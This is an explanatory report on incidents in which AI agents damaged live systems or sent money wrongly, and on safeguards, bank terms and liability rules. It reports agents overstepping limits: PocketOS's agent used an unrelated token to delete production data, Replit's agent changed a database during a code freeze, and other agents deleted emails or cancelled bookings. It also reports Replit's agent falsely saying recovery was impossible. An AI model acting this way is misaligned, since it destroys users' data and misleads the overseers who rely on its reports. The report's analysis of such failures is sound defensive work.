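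Using different models should also help, since they are less likely to miss the same errors, but the evidence for this is weak. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed models on web research. Centralized mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams did 2.0 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. These tests measured completed tasks, not caught errors, and many of the teams paired a strong model with a weaker one, so they don't show how well two equally good models would check each other.

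A simpler measure is to warn agents that what they read may be wrong. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a one-sentence warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents decided by vote, and it didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. But these agents had only one passage to judge, and a similar reminder tested by Kraishan didn't help in longer tasks.

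## Live systems damaged by unchecked answers

The invented package name react-codeshift remained in public files for three months without known harm, but when an agent can change a live system, a wrong assumption can do damage within seconds. Agents deleted one company's database in July 2025 and another's in April 2026. In March 2026, an agent's bad advice exposed internal data at Meta.

The people in these incidents also had wrong beliefs, including some about the safeguards they relied on. An agent's "assumption" here means whatever had to be true for its action to make sense, since nobody can observe what the model believed.

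### PocketOS: a test fix that deleted live data

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a detailed account of what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, published another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

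An AI agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the live production database customers relied on.

| Step | Assumption | Check that would have exposed it | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane creates an access token for managing web domains and leaves it in a file | The token can only manage domains | Looking up what the token allows | Crane, or Railway when it issued the token |
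| The agent meets the mismatch | Deleting a volume is a reasonable fix | Asking Crane | The agent |
| The agent finds the token in an unrelated file | It may use any token it finds | Asking what the token is for | The agent, or Cursor's software |
| The agent sends the delete command | The volume belongs only to staging | Looking up which environments use the volume | The agent, or Railway's software |
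| Crane needs a backup | Deleting a volume leaves its backups intact | Reading Railway's documentation or practicing a restore | Crane, before the incident |

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It was a single web request, and Railway's software carried it out at once because the token was valid. Developers' scripts had long used this interface, and it had no confirmation step. When a person made the same deletion in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing anything.

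Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one. Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it isn't clear that anyone had a chance to refuse the command.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

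In an April 27 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back, so earlier reports of lasting gaps, such as The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026), are out of date.

Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which of these Railway used to restore the data. Either way, Crane was wrong to think that his newest recoverable backup was three months old, but only Railway could have known that, and even its support staff may not have. After another customer lost a volume through the same interface on April 13, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that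 such deletions were immediate and permanent.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to backup deletions and to deletions through this interface. Its only promise about tokens is to review how it shows users what each one allows.

### Replit: told that recovery was impossible

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. The agent then deleted live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

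| Step | Assumption | Check that would have exposed it | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin builds and tests the app | The test version has its own database | Changing a test record and looking for it in the live app | Lemkin, or Replit by telling him |
| Lemkin orders a freeze on all changes | The agent will obey | Looking at whether it had obeyed earlier freezes | Lemkin |
| The agent's database queries return nothing, and it runs a command that changes the database | The command will do no harm | Asking Lemkin, or checking which database the command would change | The agent |
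| The agent says that nobody can restore the records | Replit's rollback feature doesn't cover databases | Reading Replit's documentation or trying the feature | The agent or Lemkin |

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* admits the first mistake, saying the team never thought the two versions would share one database. Lemkin had evidence against the second assumption. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he complained that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", but he kept using it with live data.

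Lemkin's suspicion of the agent was more useful after the deletion, when it led him to try a rollback. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

Lemkin caught the agent's false answer, but he came close to missing it. SaaStr says the agent's claim "nearly prevented data recovery", and Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on its word. This answer was also easier to check than most false answers, because he could test it by trying a rollback. The Stack (2025) quotes a quick-start guide in which Replit said that a rollback reversed database changes, and with the records already missing, Lemkin had little to lose by trying.

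Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget. A company spokesman later told IT Brew, in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer and that Replit now makes it search the documentation. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans.

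### Meta: bad advice on an internal forum

According to Futurism, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorized to view. OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* identifies this employee as the one who had asked the question.

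The agent posted its answer before the engineer using it could read it and decide whether to share it. The employee who followed the advice assumed it was correct. The employee could have asked a colleague who knew the system, tried the change on data that didn't matter, or checked who had access immediately after making the change. Futurism doesn't say what the advice was, so it is hard to judge how obvious the error was. People who ask a question often don't know enough to recognize a wrong answer, which would have made this employee a weak final check.

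Meta rated the incident at the second-highest level on its severity scale. It said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

Meta's spokesperson attributed the incident mainly to human error, saying the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as a disclaimer and the employee's own reply showed. According to the spokesperson, the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and the exposure wouldn't have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". The spokesperson added that a person could have given the same bad advice.

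This is partly convincing, because a person did make the change. But the agent also acted when it posted on the forum. The engineer had asked only for an analysis, and the post gave an unreviewed answer to somebody who was ready to use it. Meta also has an interest in describing the failure as one employee's mistake. If the employee did see the disclaimer, the case is evidence that labeling an answer as a bot's doesn't ensure that anyone checks it.

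### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

After the deletions, Crane and Lemkin asked their agents what had happened. Crane's agent wrote it had "guessed instead of verifying", and Crane presented this as a written confession. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when he asked for a score, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

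A model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text in its context. That text may include a record of the agent's commands, so the model can describe accurately what it did, but the text doesn't necessarily show why the model chose those commands. It also includes information that arrived after the model acted: the data is gone, and an angry user is asking about it. The model is then likely to apologize for guessing, whatever led to the deletion. Drew Breunig made the same point about users who took Claude's apologies as proof of sabotage.

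Crane's agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the facts, but so would several other explanations, such as the model never having considered which environment the volume belonged to. To tell these apart, an investigator could read what the model wrote before it sent the command. A better test would be to recreate the situation many times with small changes, such as putting the word "production" in the volume's name, and count how often the agent still deleted the volume.

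The agent may also have accepted too much blame. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule doesn't literally cover it, but most people would have understood that the rule's purpose does.

Accusations against an agent can be as unreliable as its confessions. SaaStr says Replit's agent tried to conceal the deletion and "lied" about recovery, but if Masad is right about the missing documentation, the agent may simply have given a wrong answer. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent invented 4,000 user records to hide the damage, but The Register lists those records among the agent's other errors and doesn't connect them with the deletion.

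The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to treat the details with caution because the chatbot supplied some of them. That caution applies mainly to why the agent acted. Railway has independently confirmed the command and the token's permissions, which is enough to identify the missing safeguards.

### What each safeguard would have changed

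| Incident | Confirmation by a person | Narrower permissions | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably prevents the deletion, since Crane hadn't asked for one | Prevents it if the token can change only domains | Makes the loss quick to reverse |
| Replit | Prevents it if the prompt says that the database is live | Prevents it if the agent can't reach live records | Helps only if it also preserves overwritten records |
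| Meta | Lets the first engineer read the advice, with an uncertain result | Keeps the agent from posting, and might keep one employee from widening access alone | None |

A correct belief at the right moment would have prevented all three incidents, but this is the hardest of these protections to guarantee because the agent, or the person reading its answer, has to be right every time. The experiments in earlier sections show how often both fail. Narrowing a permission once limits the damage from later mistakes, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Backups largely determine how bad a deletion is. PocketOS and SaaStr both lost live data, but SaaStr had a working rollback and recovered quickly, while PocketOS and its customers spent a weekend without three months of records.

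The wrong belief mattered more at Meta, because restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure. It isn't clear whether the permission was excessive. Some employees need to be able to change who can see data, and the published accounts don't establish whether this employee should have needed a colleague's approval.

### Confirmation steps

Crane argues that destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message or email. An agent can type "DELETE" into a confirmation box as easily as it can send the original command. A separate message would also reach someone who had told the agent to run without asking for approval.

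A good approval prompt would identify what is at risk in words that a tired user is unlikely to misread, such as "Delete the live database of PocketOS?" rather than "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" Crane would also have had reason to refuse because the routine task he had given the agent involved no deletion. Approval fatigue is less of a problem when such prompts are rare, so there is a case for reserving them for actions that people can't undo.

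Lemkin's case is less certain. He had forbidden changes, so he might have rejected any request to make one. But he believed the test version had its own database. If he had been asked only whether to update "the database", he could have approved the loss of his live records while thinking he was changing test data.

Huang sees a general problem in people approving single operations when the harm comes from the outcome of many. He writes that a record could show 47 approvals without showing where they led. Lemkin's confusion about the databases fits this problem, but the two deletions are otherwise poor examples, because each came from one command that a person who understood it could have stopped.

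An instruction to wait for approval is much weaker than software that enforces the wait. Huang describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages. Yue noticed quickly and sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent had no control that would stop it when she objected, and it continued until she shut down the program.

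### Permissions limited by place and by action

Crane and Railway disagree about whether developers could limit a token's access. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says developers could already choose a token for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and could limit a project token to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

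These limits mostly restrict the environments where a token works rather than the actions it permits. A staging-only token should have stopped the agent from deleting the production volume. But Crane had created his token to manage his services' domains, presumably including live ones. If that required access to production, the narrower token Abdelwahab describes might still have allowed the deletion. A token that could only add and remove domains would not have let the agent delete a volume in either environment.

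A refused command also gives the agent an explicit error, and in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents usually reported a denied permission honestly. But an agent may also look for a way around an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. Every credential the agent can find therefore needs narrow permissions, including old ones in forgotten files. Railway's newer connection for agents avoids leaving tokens in files. The user signs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent may reach, and gives it access that soon expires.

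According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent's sessions now use the development database, while the published app uses a separate one. This limit on access would have protected Lemkin's live records even if the agent had ignored every instruction, but it wouldn't have made the agent's answer about recovery more accurate.

### Delayed deletion and recovery

With delayed deletion, the service marks data for removal and erases it later, so a person has time to cancel. Crane discovered the loss quickly enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so under the current rule Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon.

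A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent wouldn't help if an agent deleted the accounts database at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until Monday morning, because the delay would have expired on Sunday. Many companies don't check their systems over the weekend, so an agent running then is especially likely to make mistakes unnoticed. Sending the owner a message when the delay begins would help if someone read it.

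Delaying the deletion of a database doesn't protect the records inside it, because an agent can overwrite every row without deleting the database. Replit now offers recovery in both cases. In October 2025, it introduced a seven-day period in which customers can recover a deleted database (Replit, 2025). Replit's *Data recovery* describes a second feature, which returns a live database to its state at an earlier moment, up to 7 or 28 days back depending on the customer's plan.

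The same page warns that rolling back an app doesn't restore its live database. A person who remembered Lemkin's success and tried the ordinary rollback today would get the old code back but not the live records. The agent's answer that a rollback wouldn't work was false in July 2025 but would be close to the truth now. Recovery procedures change, so people and agents need to check the current documentation instead of relying on memory.

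Backups need a similar check. Railway's *Backups* offers daily, weekly and monthly copies and keeps the monthly ones for 89 days, but Crane's experience shows that keeping copies longer gives little protection if one command can make them all unavailable. He could have discovered this by deleting a test volume and trying to restore it.

Companies can also make ordinary changes easier to reverse. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that agents should leave critical changes to fixed scripts, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the steps to restore it. Such a file would help if an agent overwrote a supplier's account number, but it wouldn't bring back money already sent to the wrong account. In the same article, Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik warned that bank transfers are among the actions that are harder to undo.

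## Payments and prices set by AI agents

PocketOS got its records back because Railway still had a copy, but a payment can't be undone by restoring a copy. If an agent sends money to the wrong person, the agent's owner gets it back only if that person returns it, a bank reverses the payment, or a court orders repayment.

### A gift worth at least 800 times too much

Lobstar Wilde is an experimental trading agent created by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. It has a cryptocurrency wallet and talks to people on X. On February 22, 2026, a user asked it for 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency) to pay for his uncle's medical treatment. *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* (Rabbit, 2026) puts the value of that amount at about $300. The agent instead sent 52,439,283 LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of all LOBSTAR in existence.

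Pash published an explanation, which The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) summarizes. The error seems to have developed like this:

1. The agent's session crashed. The wallet files survived, so the agent could still spend, but it lost its record of how many tokens it already owned.
2. It saw the full balance in the wallet and took it for a recent purchase.
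3. It sent that amount to the user who had asked for help.
4. The transfer came from the right wallet and the wallet held enough tokens, so it went through, at 4:32 p.m. UTC.
5. The agent then noticed. HodlFM (2026) quotes its post, which says that it had meant to send four dollars and "accidentally sent him my entire holdings".

According to this account, the tools returned correct numbers, including the balance, but the agent had lost the information it needed to interpret the balance.

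ForkLog (2026) reports a different explanation from a user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from an API and sent a thousand times as many. This fits the size of the error. But if the agent sent everything it had, the intended gift would have to match a thousandth of its holdings to five digits. That would be quite a coincidence, and Pash's explanation doesn't require it. The agent may not have sent everything, though, because over the next few hours it sent other users tokens worth $500, so it had either kept some or obtained more.

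Code could have caught either error by converting the amount to dollars and comparing it with the request before making the transfer. Published values of the transfer range from about $250,000 to $441,788, so the gift was at least 800 times too large. Those values overstate what the tokens would fetch. HodlFM reports that the recipient immediately sold them for a little over $40,000.

### False refunds and an 85% discount

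Two other cases from 2026 come from Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. Walter described them to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeats them without naming the companies involved. Teramind benefits when employers worry about what their staff do with AI, so the details need more confirmation.

In one case, an employee of a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, more than 18,000 people received emails in less than six hours wrongly telling them of a refund or a canceled order. Thousands of recipients contacted customer service. In another, a marketing employee at an electronics company used AI to set and publish prices, and a mistake in the prompt led it to list a flagship device at an 85% discount. The price stayed up for three hours,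 and more than 700 customers ordered the device.

Both cases began with a person's faulty instruction, and the AI may have followed it exactly. Nobody seems to have read the first message or looked at the new price before customers did. Someone writing 18,000 emails by hand would have had many chances to notice the mistake before sending most of them.

Walter doesn't say whether the electronics company honored the orders. If the device normally cost $1,000 and the company delivered all 700, it gave up $595,000. Its right to refuse would depend on its terms of sale and on the law of mistake, under which courts sometimes cancel a contract made at an obviously wrong price.

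Companies also haven't settled who is responsible internally for such errors. In a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by Wharton School researchers, about a quarter blamed the employee using the AI, about a quarter blamed that employee's manager, and about a quarter blamed the risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor.

### Why payments are harder to correct

Many electronic payments settle within seconds, so a payment can be complete before anyone reads the agent's report. The recipient can then spend the money, as the recipient of the LOBSTAR tokens did, or refuse to return it. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) compares agents with Zelle, an instant payment service in US banking apps. Zelle's speed and irreversibility attracted fraudsters, and banks, regulators and customers spent years disputing who was responsible. Card purchases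 are somewhat safer because the cardholder can dispute them.

A wrong payment can also look valid by itself. If the agent in the invoice example pays $1,480 because it missed the credit note, the bank sees a familiar customer paying a familiar supplier an ordinary amount. If the agent pays the same invoice twice, each payment would be correct without the other. The bank can't see the credit note or the firm's list of paid invoices.

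### Who bears the loss in the United States

Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transfer. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it (Aguilar, *Regulation E*, 2024). A thief's transfer clearly qualifies, but an agent's mistaken transfer probably doesn't if the consumer gave the agent a password to make payments. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that such a transfer is authorized even when the agent does something the consumer didn't intend. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, also says that the limit on consumers' losses may not apply when agents are involved.

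A credit card payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks that test arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeded its instructions, although cardholders have some separate rights to dispute purchases.

These rules cover consumers, not the small firm paying its paper supplier. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists other law that can determine whether an agent's payment counts as the user's, including Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers, and the ordinary law on people who act for others.

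It is unclear whether the company that makes an AI agent must repay money the agent loses. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) imagines an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but instead loses the money on a leveraged bet. He reports that researchers argue nobody is currently obliged to repay it.

### What the banks' terms say

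In October and November 2026, several US banks changed their terms or warned customers about agents. Most were addressing cases in which a customer gives an outside company's agent their account password.

| Company | What an outside agent may do | Who bears the loss from its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Use the account at the customer's risk, unless the bank blocks it | The customer |
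| Citi | Read some data through approved services, but not log in or make transactions | The customer, even if the agent leaks the password |
| JPMorgan Chase | Read some data through approved services, but not log in | The customer |
| Bank of America | The bank tells customers not to share passwords with agents | The customer, for activity from a shared password |
| PNC | Make transactions only if the bank specifically permits it | The customer |
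| American Express | Pay by card within limits the cardholder sets | American Express promises some protection |

Wells Fargo's terms took effect on November 24. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests from an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the full terms, adds that the customer is liable when the agent exceeds its authority. A customer who withdraws the agent's permission must keep proof and remains liable until the bank has been told. A spokesperson said the bank can't always see when customers grant or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the agent carries on and the customer can prove they told it to stop.

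Wells Fargo's rule on unintended payments is older than its section on AI. The bank's previous terms, in its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already made customers responsible for all actions a human delegate took in their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". But the bank gives a human delegate a separate username, and the customer can let the delegate view an account but not move money. An agent using the customer's own password is not restricted in this way.

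Citi's terms go further in one respect. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that Citi customers could be liable if an agent misunderstands its instructions, or if someone obtains the password after the agent's provider leaks it. The bank says it needn't investigate whether a payment went against the customer's instructions. These terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, and TechRadar says customers face no extra liability if those tools make a mistake.

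Chase's new terms treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Reports differ on when the terms took effect. More gives October 27, 2026, while National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives January 1, 2027.

A bank's terms can't remove a federal protection, and Citi's terms apply only as far as the law allows. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* calls the legal position unsettled. The bank's terms therefore may not decide who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake, but Goodwin's reading of Regulation E suggests that many customers would still lose a dispute with the bank.

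### The banks' reasons and the customers' case

The banks' best argument is that when an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't tell the agent's mistake from a payment the customer wanted and later regretted. The National Law Review explains that such an agent looks like the customer, has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. If the bank had to refund every payment that might be an agent's mistake, customers could blame an agent whenever they changed their minds.

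Banks also have money at stake, because US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average and an agent could move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3 to 5%. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. By the same estimate, paying customers 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

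The losses the banks warn about are still mostly hypothetical. Axios reported in October that some agents had contacted bank call centers or seemed to act independently, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses.

The technology investor David Sacks, quoted by The Blaze (2026), thinks banks should support agents that act for their customers. He points to American Express, whose connection to Meta's Muse agent lets users grant, limit and withdraw access. He considers read-only access a sensible first step and full access with a customer's password much riskier. Giving agents their own logins, as banks already do for human delegates, answers a good part of the banks' argument because the agent would no longer look like the customer. However, banks still couldn't tell what the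 customer had asked the agent to do.

Customers are also in a poor position to supervise agents. Realtid, citing Wired, quotes Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, as saying that consumers approve goals, not every click. Making customers pay for every mistake gives them a reason to check, but people use an agent to pay bills so that they don't have to check each one. A bank can at least refuse a payment over a limit while the customer is asleep.

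### Air Canada's chatbot

The position is different when the company's AI makes the mistake, rather than the customer's. Fortune lists Air Canada's chatbot among earlier ones that gave out wrong information. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay him.

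In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

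That last point matters for the retailer that sent false refund messages, because a customer who relied on one could argue that they had no duty to be suspicious of an email from the shop. The tribunal handles small claims and its decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, so the rule isn't settled. The argument also gives little help to a customer whose own agent made the mistake, because in that case the bank followed the instruction it received.

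### What payment controls can catch

Three controls come up repeatedly in proposals for agents that handle money. Each stops some errors, but a payment that is both ordinary and wrong can get past all of them:

| Error | Spending limit of $2,000 per payment | Signed authorization | Hold on unusual payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gift worth $250,000 instead of $300 | Stops it | Stops it if the authorization states the amount | Stops it if someone responds |
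| $1,480 to the right supplier instead of $1,250 | Misses it | Stops it only if the user signed for $1,250 | Probably misses it |
| $1,250 to a stranger's account | Misses it | Stops it if the authorization has the right account number | Probably stops it if the bank looks for new recipients |
| The same invoice paid twice | Misses it | Stops it if each authorization works only once | May stop it |

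### Spending limits

American Express lets cardholders limit what an AI agent can spend, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The cardholder enrolls and sets spending limits and preferred merchants in the company's app. The agent then receives a token, a substitute for the card number that it can use only within those limits. When the agent tries to pay, the card company can compare the amount and merchant with the cardholder's settings and decline the payment if they don't match.

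The card company or bank has to enforce a limit on an agent's spending, because an instruction in the agent's prompt or a warning on a payment page may not stop the agent. A commentary in SC Media describes a Melbourne gym member whose agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it canceled the booking of the person ahead of him. It could do this because the gym's software didn't check whether the agent had permission.

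A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent allowed to spend $2,000 at a time could make fifty wrong payments in an afternoon. If the firm also sets a limit of $5,000 a day, it could lose up to $5,000 each day until someone notices, or $150,000 if it reads its statements once a month. These limits cap the losses from errors but don't prevent smaller errors, such as overpaying an invoice by $230.

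### Signed statements of what the user authorized

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, records the user's permission in a signed document called a mandate. For the invoice, a payment might go like this:

1. The user tells the agent to pay the paper supplier.
2. The software turns this into a statement with definite terms, such as the recipient, the amount and the date by which the permission expires.
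3. The user reads the statement and signs it with a key on their own device.
4. The agent presents the signed statement with the payment.
5. The companies handling the payment check the signature and compare the payment with the terms. If the agent, or a router between it and the model, has changed the account number, the two no longer match.

The user can sign a statement of the exact purchase or set conditions in advance and let the agent choose. Signing an exact statement lets the user catch more errors, but only if they check it, as with an approval prompt. If the agent missed the credit note and wrote $1,480 into the statement, the user may sign without opening the invoice. The signature then proves that the user agreed to the wrong amount, which could make it harder to recover the money.

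Conditions set in advance leave more room for error. For example, *Buy paper for under $1,500* permits a bad purchase at $1,499. But such conditions make some disputes clearer. *Regulation and Compliance*, an anonymous online guide, describes an agent that has permission to buy a flight for under $500 and spends $520. It says the credit card rules don't clearly settle whether the purchase is unauthorized. Software that checks the stated conditions before the payment can avoid this question.

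American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* lists four things a bank needs to confirm: that it has the right person, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do this. Signatures are good evidence for the first three, but they help with the fourth only as far as the signed statement captures what the customer meant.

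A mandate would also have been an odd fit for Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked for the money and the agent decided to give it, so its owner, Pash, had no particular payment to authorize. Pash could still have signed a general condition, such as a maximum value for any gift.

### Delays and human approval

Banks can also compare a payment's amount and recipient with the account's history. If the payment is unusual, the bank holds it and asks the customer to confirm or cancel it through a channel the agent doesn't control. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, says it is working with AI companies on this.

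Suppose a bank holds unusual-looking payments until the customer confirms them. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and half of the wrong payments and 5% of the correct ones look unusual, the bank would hold about 100 correct payments for each wrong one. A customer who has confirmed the last 99 may well confirm the next without checking it. Holding only first payments to a new account would interrupt customers less often and would catch a payment to a stranger's account, but not an extra $230 sent to a supplier the firm pays every month.

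If the customer doesn't reply and the payment goes through after a day, the delay protects only people who read their messages. If the payment expires instead, an unanswered message can leave a supplier unpaid.

Catching the overpayment requires comparing the bill with other records, such as the purchase order and any credit notes. The firm has these and the bank usually doesn't, so the firm's own software should make this check before the agent can pay.

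Payment checks don't catch mistaken prices either. When 700 people order a device at an 85% discount, their payments are authorized, within their limits and for exactly the amount on the page, so banks have no reason to stop them. The seller's software could refuse any price below cost, or hold a price cut of more than, say, 30% until a second employee confirms it. Genuine sales that large are rare enough that the employee might read each request before confirming it.
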